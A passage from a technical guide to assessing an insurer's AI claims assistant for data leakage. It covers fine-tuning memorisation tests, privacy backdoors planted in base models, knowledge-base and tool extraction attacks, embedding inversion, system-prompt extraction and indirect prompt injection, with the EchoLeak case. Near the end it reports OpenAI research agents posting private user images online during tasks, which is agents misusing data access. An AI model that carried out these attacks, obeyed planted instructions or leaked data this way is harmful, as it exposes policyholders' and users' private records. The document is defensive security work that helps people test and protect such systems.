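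A small fine-tuning set raises the risk that a model will repeat its training data. The insurer's decisions come to about 60 million tokens, while leading models train on trillions, and engineers often train on a small set several times. Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, add that an attacker can compare the fine-tuned model with its base to see what changed. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) measured how fine-tuning affected extraction from a model that fills gaps in text. Extraction was close to zero before the model was fine-tuned on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. After five passes over the emails, the attacks reached a precision of 18 to 35%.

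Models fine-tuned with adapters seem to memorise less than fully fine-tuned ones. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found far less copying with adapters in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models. But it can still be possible to detect which records an adapter was trained on. Segal and colleagues cite a test that distinguished training records from other records with a score of about 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

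The layout of the training examples may matter more than the number of copies. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), a group at OpenAI, tested this in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They planted dummy records in fine-tuning data, each with a random four-digit code that the model had to write in its answer. In some runs the question also contained the code, and in others they had blanked it out. Afterwards they hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. If the true code has rank *r*,

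exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(*r*)

A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29, and one ranked in the middle, where chance would put it, has an exposure of 1. For GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, median exposure stayed below 1.2 after 64 appearances when the question contained the code, because the model had learned to copy the code from the question instead of storing it. When the question left the code out, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

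The insurer's engineers should remove names from both the claim files and the handlers' decisions. If they remove them only from the files, the model has to memorise the names to reproduce the decisions. The assessor should also check whether the model is trained to predict the text of the claim files or only the decisions. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular training programs include the input by default. The model then has to predict a name the first time it occurs in a file, when there is no earlier mention to copy.

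### How many tries it takes

The usual test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a training record, has it choose the likeliest token at every step and checks whether the next 50 match. Hayes and colleagues object that real services choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a record appears in one sampled answer with probability *p*, it appears at least once in *n* tries with probability

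1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At *p* = 0.001, a single test comes back clean 99.9% of the time, and even 100 tests find the record only 9.5% of the time. For a 90% chance, the attacker needs

*n* = log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 2,302

tries. Ten policyholder accounts asking 20 questions a day could make that many in 12 days, so a single clean test proves very little.

The insurer can calculate *p* without sampling because it holds the weights. Its engineers feed the model the true record and multiply the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, *p* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and an attacker needs about 446 tries for a 90% chance of extracting the record.

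The usual test fails if the correct token ranks second even once, so it can miss text that random sampling would produce. In one such case, random sampling produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time. On 10,000 Enron emails from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, the usual test extracted 1.3% from the 2.8-billion-parameter version, while random sampling with enough tries extracted 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the usual test extracted 3.07% and random sampling extracted 16.07%.

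With enough tries, a model might also produce a text by coincidence. Hayes and colleagues checked this with emails that Pythia had not seen. Within 500,000 tries, 0.3% of the unseen emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

### Recovering a record and recognising one

Membership inference is easier than extraction in one respect, since the attacker already has the record and only wants to know whether the model was trained on it. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) argues that membership inference and extraction are separate risks, although many assessors treat a good result on membership tests as a sign that extraction is also unlikely.

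A membership test measures how much training changed the probability of a text, while extraction depends on the probability itself. Suppose the base model writes a standard refusal paragraph with probability 0.40 and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.45. Anyone can extract the paragraph, but the small difference is little evidence of whether it was in the training set. If training raises the probability of a policy number from one in a billion to one in a million, the thousandfold increase reveals that the number was in the training set. But an attacker would need about 2.3 million tries for a 90% chance of extracting it.

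The paper's own measure is the number of tries that the best-placed attacker would need. If the correct token is *r*-th in the model's ranking, its probability cannot exceed 1/*r*. An attacker who controls the sampling settings can approach that limit by allowing only the top *r* tokens and making them equally likely. For a passage of *l* tokens, the chance of success in one try is therefore at most

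*p* = 1 / (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₗ)

The paper reports the result in bits, *b* = −log₂ *p*, so extraction takes about 2ᵇ tries. If 47 tokens of a 50-token passage rank first, two rank second and one ranks fifth, then *p* is 1/20 and *b* is 4.3. This measure is deliberately pessimistic, because a real attacker doesn't know the correct ranks.

In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Enron emails, the passages easiest to extract only partly overlapped with those easiest to recognise as training data. Repetitive boilerplate was easy to extract, and so was text with wording so distinctive that the opening nearly determines the rest. Some passages the model had never trained on were also easy to extract, so a test needs to include unseen text for comparison.

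The group also measured extraction of book passages from Llama-3.1-8B. At 32 bits, or about four billion tries, 20% of passages were extractable. Further training, including a step that discourages verbatim repetition, cut this to 0.4%, and limits on the interface cut it to 0.03%.

The argument is stronger for copyright than for privacy. If the base model would have written the refusal paragraph anyway, the insurer's training did not reveal it. The paper's formal proof is also weaker than its examples, because it compares upper limits on the two risks, not the risks themselves. Even so, an assessor who wants to know whether the model can leak claim files should measure extraction directly.

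Extraction has worked on commercial models too. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to print training text with prompts, such as one word repeated many times, that made it abandon its usual style of answering. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) recounts that researchers later fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. Those articles came from ChatGPT's earlier training, not from the fine-tuning data. If the claims assistant prints a news article, the text probably came from its base model in the same way, but a claim file would be a leak of the insurer's own data.

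### Base models built to leak

The company that trained the insurer's base model could have prepared it to reveal the data a customer later used to fine-tune it. Researchers have demonstrated three versions of this attack, known as a privacy backdoor.

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered some of a model's weights so that each altered unit responds to very few training records. When fine-tuning reaches one of those records, the training step writes it into the unit's weights and switches the unit off, which protects the stored record from later updates. Someone who obtains the fine-tuned weights can then read the record. They recovered dozens of training examples from image and text models, including nearly perfect sentences. However, they tested only full fine-tuning of fairly small classifiers, leaving adapters for future work, and the changes reduced accuracy.

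Another paper called *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes it easier to tell which records were used for fine-tuning. The attacker already has a list of candidate records and trains the base model to memorise them before the customer fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning then strengthens the model's memory of the records in the customer's data and weakens its memory of the others. With clinical notes, the attack raised the share of training records that the attacker could identify from 2.4% to 93.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The attacker needs the model's logits, so this version doesn't work if the interface returns only text. The main experiments used a language model with only 125 million parameters.

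Zhang and colleagues' attack poses the greatest risk to the claims assistant because it needs only the model's text answers. The provider trains the base model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating questions from its training data. After a customer fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat the customer's questions, which for the insurer would be claim files. In tests on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning questions word for word. The figure rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew the questions' opening words.

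The attack is slow through an ordinary account. The group tried at least 50 opening words and drew 2,000 answers for each, up to 100,000 in total. At 20 questions a day each, ten accounts would need 500 days to draw that many, although they would recover some files much sooner.

A customer could look for the backdoor by asking the model, in several wordings, to repeat its training questions. The results below are for a seven-billion-parameter model:

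| Base model | Prompt used in the test | Questions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered | The attacker's instruction | 9.1% |
| Untampered | A reworded instruction | 4.6% |
| Tampered, plain-English trigger | The same instruction | 39.6% |
| Tampered, plain-English trigger | A reworded instruction | 26.7% |
| Tampered, nonsense trigger | The same nonsense instruction | 35.9% |
| Tampered, nonsense trigger | A reworded plain-English instruction | 6.2% |

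The check exposes a plain-English trigger but not a nonsense one. The table also shows that an untampered model can leak nearly a tenth of the questions it was fine-tuned on.

A matching hash won't help if the original provider tampered with the file, because the hash only confirms that the customer has the provider's file. Training on the decisions alone should help more, since Zhang and colleagues trace the attack to training on the questions.

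### Running the test

The insurer can plant dummy records, often called canaries, before it trains the adapter. Its engineers could invent 200 claims, put a random eight-digit reference in each decision, then randomly select 100 for training and keep the other 100 as controls. The dummies should look like real claims, with the sensitive detail in the same place. If real decisions repeat details from the file, some dummy decisions should too.

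Dummies should be repeated as often as the real data, because heavily repeated ones can distort the results for the rest. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests on GPT-OSS-20B, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 on their own, but 13.29, the maximum, when other dummies appeared more often in the same run.

The position of the dummies matters as well. These are the median exposures for codes that appeared eight times:

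| Position in training | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. If it falls towards zero by the end of training, the last records have little effect on the model. An insurer that adds its dummies last could therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to the rest of its data. Spreading the dummies evenly through the training data avoids this.

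After training, the engineers give the model the start of each dummy claim and calculate the probability that it will produce the claim's reference number. They repeat this for the controls, and on a second adapter trained without any dummy claims, which adds about $54 for each training pass. They should run each prompt in three versions, with the reference number hidden, visible or replaced by a different number. The model is copying from the prompt if it writes the replacement, and has memorised the original number if it writes it when the number is hidden.

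Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that dummy codes are only a rough guide to how a model treats real medical or financial details. The engineers should therefore run the same calculation on real claim decisions used in training and compare the results with those for decisions they held back.

They also need to sample answers through the policyholder website, because its system prompt and filters affect the answers. If *n* tries produce no leak, they can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Showing that *p* is below 0.001 for one prompt therefore takes about 3,000 answers without a leak.

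The insurer should set the pass mark before it sees any results. Hayes and colleagues suggest basing it on the number of queries an attacker could afford, which the service can enforce with rate limits. Ten accounts could ask 6,000 questions in 30 days. To keep the chance of extracting a particular medical record below 1%, *p* must be no higher than

0.01 / 6,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁶

Confirming this by sampling would take about 1.8 million clean answers per record, so the engineers have to rely on calculated probabilities. The limit should be lower if an attacker would accept any of the 60,000 records, because the attacker then has more chances to succeed. The insurer could allow a higher limit for standard paragraphs.

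### Reducing the risk

*Removing duplicates* takes little effort and directly reduces repetition. An exact search will miss a claim that two handlers worded slightly differently, so the engineers should also look for near-duplicates and for names that recur across files. Liu, Evans and Xiong warn that removing too many near-duplicates could make the remaining text more distinctive and easier to extract. They infer this from the kinds of text that were easy to extract, not from an experiment that removed duplicates.

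*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let *D* and *D′* be datasets that differ by one record, and let *S* be any set of models that training might produce. The method is differentially private at level ε if

P(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(training on *D′* gives a model in *S*)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Engineers cap each record's influence on every training step and add random noise. Most versions of this method allow a small probability that the limit fails. An attacker has a one in 100 million chance of guessing a random eight-digit number. Ignoring the small probability of failure, training can raise that chance to at most one in 37 million at ε = 1, or about one in 33,500 at ε = 8. If the chance reached the ε = 8 limit, 77,000 tries would give the attacker a 90% chance of guessing the number.

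Some developers accept a high ε because they expect real leaks to stay far below the limit it sets. Feng and Tramèr showed that a tampered base model can bring leaks close to that limit, so a high ε is unsafe unless the customer trusts the base model. The guarantee also covers one record at a time, so ε is effectively three times as large for a claimant with three files.

The noise makes the model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues and Segal and colleagues describe the loss as often substantial, but it varies by task, so the insurer would have to compare the versions with and without noise on its held-back decisions. At 40,000 claims a year, each percentage point of accuracy lost means 400 more wrong answers a year. The strictest setting may not be worth the lost accuracy, because lowering ε did not cut extraction by orders of magnitude in Liu, Evans and Xiong's tests.

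Segal and colleagues propose a less demanding alternative that combines two fine-tuned models at each token. If only one model has memorised a record, the other keeps that record's probability low. The method also resets most token probabilities to those of the base model, keeping only the few changes that matter most. The group reports strong protection with no visible loss of quality. However, the insurer would have to run three models for every answer, and a record that both fine-tuned models had memorised could still leak.

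*Output filters* can block an answer that repeats a claim file word for word, but they miss the same facts in a paraphrase, a translation or a number written out in words. A filter also needs a reference to compare answers with, and keeping a copy of the claim files on the answering servers would break ETSI's rule on private training data. The servers could store hashes of short passages instead of readable text, but the filter would still catch only exact repeats.

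For the claims assistant, the engineers should start by training only on the decisions and removing names and reference numbers from both the files and the decisions. Neither step adds noise, and a claimant's name has no bearing on whether a burst pipe is covered. They should then repeat the planted-record test, and consider differential privacy only if the adapter still fails.

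## Testing how much of the documents and instructions users can reconstruct

The 20,000 passages in the claims assistant's retrieval index are easier to extract than any claim file its adapter has memorised. The model has to reproduce a memorised file from its weights, but the application pastes the relevant passages into the prompt whenever someone asks a question, and the assistant is meant to pass on their contents.

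### How correct answers add up to a copy

Each question fetches only the five passages with the nearest vectors, so questions about burst pipes and storm damage fetch different parts of the index. Someone who keeps changing the subject and saves the answers gradually collects the whole index, even if every answer is correct and harmless by itself.

*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) defines the attacker's aim as obtaining as many unique documents as possible. This requires the retriever to return passages the attacker hasn't seen and the model to repeat them word for word. Many attackers need less than that. For example, a claimant's lawyer can learn the highest permitted settlement for water damage from a paraphrase.

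According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), the 2024 attack RAG-Thief uses a small language model to guess what comes before and after each recovered passage, then uses the guesses to fetch neighbouring passages. A revised version, CopyBreakRAG, also tries distant subjects. *Feedback-Guided Extraction of Knowledge Base from Retrieval-Augmented LLM Applications* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CopyBreakRAG, reports that it extracted over 70% of the data from applications on the commercial platforms OpenAI's GPTs and ByteDance's Coze.

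RAG-Thief orders the model to copy out its passages, and a filter can recognise such an order. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes IKEA, an attack that gives no such order. It lists concepts related to the collection's subject and asks an ordinary question about each, avoiding concepts that produced nothing useful before. With 256 questions to a medical system, it extracted 87% of the maximum number of distinct passages that this many questions could retrieve. A set of three input defences completely blocked the other three attacks in the comparison but had no effect on IKEA. The answers IKEA obtained shared little wording with the original passages but were much closer in meaning.

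The group also built a substitute system from the answers to 512 questions about Pokémon. The substitute got 43% of multiple-choice questions right, while the original system scored 94% in another of the group's tests. The substitute was useful but far from complete, although the paper's abstract describes its performance as close to the original's.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks on four collections. The table shows the share of fetched passages that were new to the attacker, with and without a rule that makes the system ignore passages below a minimum similarity to the question.

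| Attack | How it chooses questions | New passages, no minimum | New passages, with minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandText | Random sentences from a language model | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| RandToken | Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| RandEmb | Tokens fitted to random points among the vectors | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | Tokens fitted to points far from earlier finds | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | Guesses at neighbouring text, and distant subjects | 26.5% | 22.4% |
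| IKEA | Ordinary questions on related concepts | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The minimum works best against DGEA and RandEmb because their questions are strings of tokens that don't resemble any real passage. DGEA also did much worse when its embedding model differed from its target's. IKEA's share rose, probably because the minimum removed irrelevant passages from the total.

IKEA did far worse here than in the tests by Wang and colleagues, who invented it. Three of the four collections came from the same sources as theirs, and they had reported 61 to 87% on those. Here IKEA's average over all four was 24.5%, so it averaged at most 33% on those three, even if it found nothing new in the fourth. *LeakDojo* (2026) also got better results from RAG-Thief than from IKEA on all four of its measures, with models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The results depend on how each group set up its system, so an assessor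 has to test the actual system being assessed.

### Extraction through an agent's tools

The claims assistant searches its index with the user's own question, but for the policy database, the model decides whether to call the tool and what to put in the request. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether this extra step protects the data behind a tool.

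An attacker faces two obstacles. The agent may pick a different tool from the one the attacker is targeting, for example by sending a question about refund rules to the product FAQ. It may also shorten the query, so that a detailed description of symptoms becomes "headache" and many different questions fetch the same records.

Their attack, ToolSiphon, overcomes the first obstacle by looking for phrases that describe the target tool but not its rivals. It scores each phrase *c* in the target's description as

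*m*(*c*) = sim(*c*, target) − max sim(*c*, rival phrase)

A phrase with a similarity of 0.8 to the target and 0.7 to a rival scores 0.1. One with similarities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.4, so it is a better choice even though it fits the target less closely. To overcome the second obstacle, the attack builds the next question around names, identifiers and other short facts from earlier answers, because an agent that shortens a long description will usually keep a name.

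The group gave an agent ten tools, including the target tool and two others with similar functions. The targets were document-retrieval tools holding medical consultations or financial phrases, databases of marketing emails or Pokémon, and search engines for Chinese law or documents about gender bias. Each held 200 records, and the attacker had 200 questions. Coverage is the share of distinct records recovered, and fidelity is how closely the recovered text matches the original in wording or meaning. A record counted towards coverage only if another language model, which agreed closely with human reviewers, judged that the recovered text kept the record's core information.

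| Attack | Coverage | Fidelity of wording | Fidelity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSiphon, with rough descriptions of the other tools | 74.3% | 83.2% | 90.2% |
| ToolSiphon, without them | 66.3% | 76.7% | 85.5% |
| Adapted IKEA, with descriptions | 47.0% | 50.2% | 63.0% |
| Adapted IKEA, without them | 42.2% | 44.7% | 57.2% |

Attackers who lacked the descriptions had a language model invent plausible rival tools, and this worked nearly as well. Reusing facts and choosing phrases both contributed to the method's results. In tests on three of the collections, reusing facts alone gave 56.7% coverage, but much of the text came from the wrong tools. With phrase choice alone, less of the text came from the wrong tools, but coverage was only 29.0%.

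Ordinary use also exposes records, but more slowly. On the medical tool, 200 expert-level exam questions exposed 41% of the records and 1,000 exposed 53%, though the answers reproduced little of the original wording. ToolSiphon recovered 82% with 200 questions.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the collections were small enough for the attacker to have one question per record. Coverage fell when the collection grew to 700 and then 1,000 records but the number of questions stayed the same. The insurer's index is 20 times the size of the 1,000-record collection.

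Zang's group tested five defences. A keyword filter lowered coverage of the medical tool from 82% to 77% and barely affected the email database. A language model that checked for extraction attempts did better, but was limited because each question looked harmless by itself. Of the general defences, instructing the agent to refuse extraction requests reduced coverage the most, to 58% for medical records, 42% for emails and 63% for law. Adding noise to retrieval also helped, but it works only for document retrieval and can make honest users' answers worse. An output filter that looked for copied wording missed paraphrases and facts spread over several answers.

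The attack also worked on private agents that the group built on GPTs, Coze and Dify, all instructed not to disclose source material. It recovered less from GPTs on some collections, but no platform stopped it. Access rights did limit the attack to material that the attackers' accounts were allowed to read.

Some agents also store earlier users' requests. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) attacked a health-records agent and a shopping agent, each with 200 stored queries that it used as examples for new tasks. Their attack, MEXTRA, prompts the agent to reveal these examples through its normal actions; the shopping agent typed them into the shop's search box. Thirty prompts recovered 50 queries from the health-records agent and 26 from the shopping agent. When the health-records agent matched queries by meaning instead of spelling, the number recovered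 from it fell to between 19 and 27.

The claims assistant keeps no such memory, but its cache needs the same test if one user's question can retrieve an answer stored for another user.

### What a stolen vector index reveals

An intruder who copies the index can try to reconstruct the documents without asking the system any questions. The insurer's 20,000 vectors take up only 80 megabytes, at 1,000 numbers per vector and four bytes per number. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that vectors contain enough information to restore the text closely, a process researchers call embedding inversion. An owner might protect the vectors less carefully than the text because nobody can read a vector directly.

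In vec2text, the best-known method, the attacker trains a language model on texts and their vectors. The model guesses the text behind a stolen vector, converts the guess into a vector, compares the two vectors and corrects the guess. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tests this method on three embedding models, two of them commercial. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces.

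Those texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a user's question, so the results are a better guide to the risk for cached questions than for long passages from a claims manual. But counting only exact matches understates the harm, since a reconstruction with one wrong word can still reveal an illness. Many indexes also store each passage's text beside its vector, so someone who steals the index can read the text without inverting the vectors.

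An attacker needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked texts with their vectors, according to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026). One method it describes, ALGEN, trains a text generator on the attacker's own embedding model and then learns a matrix *M* that converts the victim's vectors into the attacker's. If *v*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the two models' vectors for the same text, the attacker can choose *M* to minimise

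Σᵢ ‖*Mv*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ‖²

This takes only a few leaked examples. Zero2Text needs none. It only requires querying the insurer's embedding model, which anyone can do if the model is public or commercial.

One proposed defence multiplies every vector by a secret number *s*. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that this has no effect, because an attacker can divide each vector by its length:

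*sv* / ‖*sv*‖ = *v* / ‖*v*‖, for any positive *s*

Adding noise to the vectors makes inversion harder, but it also disturbs the similarities that the search relies on. The assessor should therefore expect vectors, including cached ones, to have the same access controls, encryption and backup rules as the documents.

### System prompts and tool descriptions

The system prompt is in the model's input for every question, so users can try to extract it too. *Just Ask* (2026) reports successful extraction from all 41 models tested. Its consistency scores, mostly around 0.85 in the published examples, compare extracted versions with each other, not with the true prompt, so a model could score well by inventing the same plausible instructions each time. An open model such as Microsoft's phi-4, one of those tested, may have had no hidden prompt to recover. The result is better evidence that models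 will produce text that looks like a system prompt than that the text is accurate.

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that extraction works less well as prompts become longer and more structured. Long prompts can still leak, however. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reconstructed the system prompts of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from leaked copies that circulate publicly. The Claude prompt had 252,127 characters, and the researchers checked it against prompts that Anthropic publishes. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) had enough recovered prompts to study their contents as engineering documents, including outdated references and contradictory instructions.

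Tool descriptions are exposed in the same way. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) explains that software using MCP puts the tools' names and descriptions into the system prompt. Tool descriptions also help an attacker reach the data. In Zang's tests, knowing roughly what the other tools did raised coverage by eight percentage points.

The insurer can measure how much of the prompt leaks better than an outsider can, because it has the original. Its engineers can add a random marker to a test copy, try a range of extraction questions and compare the answers with the original text. Even if the tests extract nothing, the prompt isn't a safe place for secrets, because a differently worded question or a different model could still reveal them.

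Passwords, access keys and customers' details therefore don't belong in the prompt or the tool descriptions. The claims assistant's prompt also contains the limit above which a senior handler reviews a claim, and a fraudster who knew it could claim slightly less to avoid review. The insurer can move this check into application code that compares the claim with the limit after the model has answered, so that the model never receives the limit.

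### How long it would take to copy the claims assistant's index

With five passages per answer, the minimum number of questions is

20,000 / 5 = 4,000

If the insurer limits each account to 100 questions a day, five times the average user's rate, one account needs 40 days and ten accounts need four. This assumes that every question retrieves five new passages and that the answers include everything in those passages.

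In practice, the results overlap. Related questions have similar vectors, and a general passage on making a claim may come up again and again. Overlap would be a problem even if each question fetched five passages at random. After *n* questions, the expected share of the index that the attacker has seen would be

1 − (1 − 5/20,000)ⁿ

After 4,000 questions, a user would have copied 63% of the passages, and reaching 90% would take about 9,200 questions. If only 24.5% of fetched passages were new, as for IKEA in Qi's benchmark, a full copy would take about 16,300 questions. At ToolSiphon's ratio of one question per record, it would take 20,000.

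| Assumption | Questions | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 4,000 | 40 days | 4 days |
| Random passages, 90% of the index | 9,200 | 92 days | 9 days |
| 24.5% of fetched passages new | 16,300 | 163 days | 16 days |
| One question per passage | 20,000 | 200 days | 20 days |

The assessor should calculate coverage separately for each type of sensitive document, because few attackers would want the whole index. If the settlement guidance takes up 400 passages, an attacker could extract it with 80 questions, which one account can ask in a day.

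A short test gives a better estimate than any of these assumptions. Engineers can ask 1,000 varied questions from a policyholder account while the server records which passages it fetches. Those questions can retrieve at most 25% of the passages, and random fetching would retrieve about 22%. If the test reaches only 8%, a full copy would take at least three times the minimum number of questions. Someone who knows the documents should then check a sample of answers, because an accurate paraphrase of a settlement limit is as damaging as a quotation.

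### Limits and their costs

| Control | Effect on copying | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions a day instead of 100 | At least 200 days for one account, 20 for ten | Many handlers would reach the limit on an ordinary day |
| Two passages per answer instead of five | At least 10,000 questions | Answers that need a third passage are incomplete |
| Summaries instead of quotations | Little original wording gets out, but facts do | Users can't check the exact clause |
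| Alarm when linked accounts have fetched 2% of the index | At least 50 accounts that the insurer can't link | False alarms for people with unusually varied questions |
| Decoy passages | Reveal copying but don't prevent it | A decoy can displace a useful passage |

*Volume limits* cause policyholders little inconvenience, because they rarely need ten answers a day. Handlers need a higher limit, but they also have employment contracts and named accounts.

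*Shorter quotations* protect wording far better than facts. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests on Vietnamese medical records, telling the model to summarise cut the overlap with the original text from 100% to about 4% for a random-token attack. It made little difference to the IKEA attack, which already collected paraphrases. Setting the minimum similarity for retrieval at 0.5 or higher stopped nearly all the attacks, but the system then missed many passages that honest users needed.

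*Coverage tracking* counts the distinct passages that each account has fetched, and adds up the counts for accounts that share payment details, addresses or devices. Zang's group calls for defences that consider cumulative exposure but didn't build one. The closest defence tested was a detector that looked for suspicious sequences of questions, which caught only 3% of IKEA's attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Counting passages uses more direct evidence, but nobody has shown how well it works. A policyholder with one claim should fetch the same few passages repeatedly, while a claims handler may legitimately read much of the index over a year, so the two groups need different thresholds. The insurer also has to keep a record of who read what, and that record is sensitive.

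*Decoy passages* are planted texts that questions from honest users should rarely retrieve. If 1% of the index were decoys, someone who collected 500 passages at random would have a 99% chance of hitting at least one. However, IKEA uses questions like those of honest users, so it would also miss most decoys. Decoys can later help the insurer check whether a rival's assistant uses its documents, a problem that *Towards Copyright Protection for Knowledge Bases of Retrieval-augmented Language Models via Reasoning* (2025) addresses. Decoys should contain true but useless facts, because a false rule about cover could lead a handler to refuse a valid claim.

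Mixing irrelevant passages into the results is riskier. When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the fetched passages with unrelated ones, IKEA's extraction rate on the Pokémon collection fell from 61% to 13%, but honest users' multiple-choice accuracy fell from 94% to zero. Guessing would score above zero, so the test may exaggerate the damage. Decoy tools have a similar drawback. Replacing both related tools with decoys that looked identical to the target but held different data cut ToolSiphon's coverage of medical records from 82% to 25%. The agent couldn't tell the tools apart either, so it would probably send honest users' questions to the wrong data too.

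The insurer can start by limiting policyholders to ten questions a day and tracking how much of the document collection each group of linked accounts has retrieved. Someone could still get the settlement guidance by asking 80 questions over eight days, so the insurer should remove those 400 passages from the index that policyholders search.

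## Checking what connected tools can be made to send out

Copying documents by asking the assistant questions requires an account, but a stranger without one can email the insurer a message containing instructions for the assistant. When a claims handler asks the assistant about the message, it may follow those instructions using the handler's access. This is called indirect prompt injection. The handler may not notice anything unusual.

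### Three links in the chain

An attack of this kind needs private data that the assistant can read, text that an outsider can write, and a way to send data out. The claims assistant has all three, a combination that Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose a builder emails a repair estimate that includes a line asking for another customer's policy details to be sent to an outside address. A claims handler asks the model for a summary of the estimate. The email and the handler's question go into the same prompt, and the model may fetch the other customer's record from the policy database, pass it to the email tool and then write an accurate summary. The handler reads the summary and moves on to the next claim without noticing the leak.

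Blocking any one step of this attack stops it. If the assistant never reads outside email, the builder's instructions don't reach it. If it can't query the database while an outside email is in the prompt, it has no policy record to send. If the email tool accepts only addresses from the claim file, the record can't go to a stranger. But a dishonest policyholder's address is already on file, so the tool should also send only data about that claim.

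Assessors can easily overlook some of the ways data can leave a system. Miggo Security found that hidden text in a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini write a summary of a user's private meetings into a new event. The attacker could often open that event, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). Google has since fixed the flaw. Besides email, the claims assistant can send data through links and images in its answers and through requests to the translation and scanning services.

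### A stolen secret and a leak without a thief

In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attacker sent one email that covered many office subjects, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it when the employee later asked about one of them. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put the most sensitive information it had into the address of an image. When the employee's browser requested the image to display it, the request carried the information to the attacker's server.

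Microsoft had defences against each step. Its injection filter missed the email, which read like instructions to a colleague. Its link remover missed an unusual link format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch pages from anywhere.

EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's context, including chat history and files it had fetched. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, according to the timeline in Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). Microsoft said no customers were affected, so the case shows only that such a theft was possible. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another set of Copilot flaws, which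 could expose a user's emails, calendar and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Microsoft has patched those too.

People also plant instructions for AI systems outside research experiments. Forcepoint, a security company, found ten examples on live web pages, including some meant to obtain access keys or a $5,000 payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. The examples are evidence of attempts but don't show that any theft succeeded.

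On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its research agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026). No outside attacker was involved. OpenAI trains models on some consumer data after a process meant to remove names and metadata, and the agents had access to this data. They posted the images while carrying out tasks, as Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* describes. The links were unlisted, and the hosting sites have removed most of the images. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the images showed, and it said it couldn't notify the users because it can't match the images to them. It has since added safeguards, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI has a rogue AI problem*.

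Nobody has reported that hostile text played any part in the OpenAI leak. Access to private data and a way to send it out can be enough for a leak, so the insurer can't rely on filtering incoming email alone. It also needs to restrict what the assistant can send.

### Whose rights a tool uses

The claims assistant's policy-database tool is a confused deputy, so a policyholder who types a neighbour's policy number might receive the neighbour's record. The system prompt can forbid this, but the model may not follow the rule, and the database can't enforce it because every request comes from the same account.

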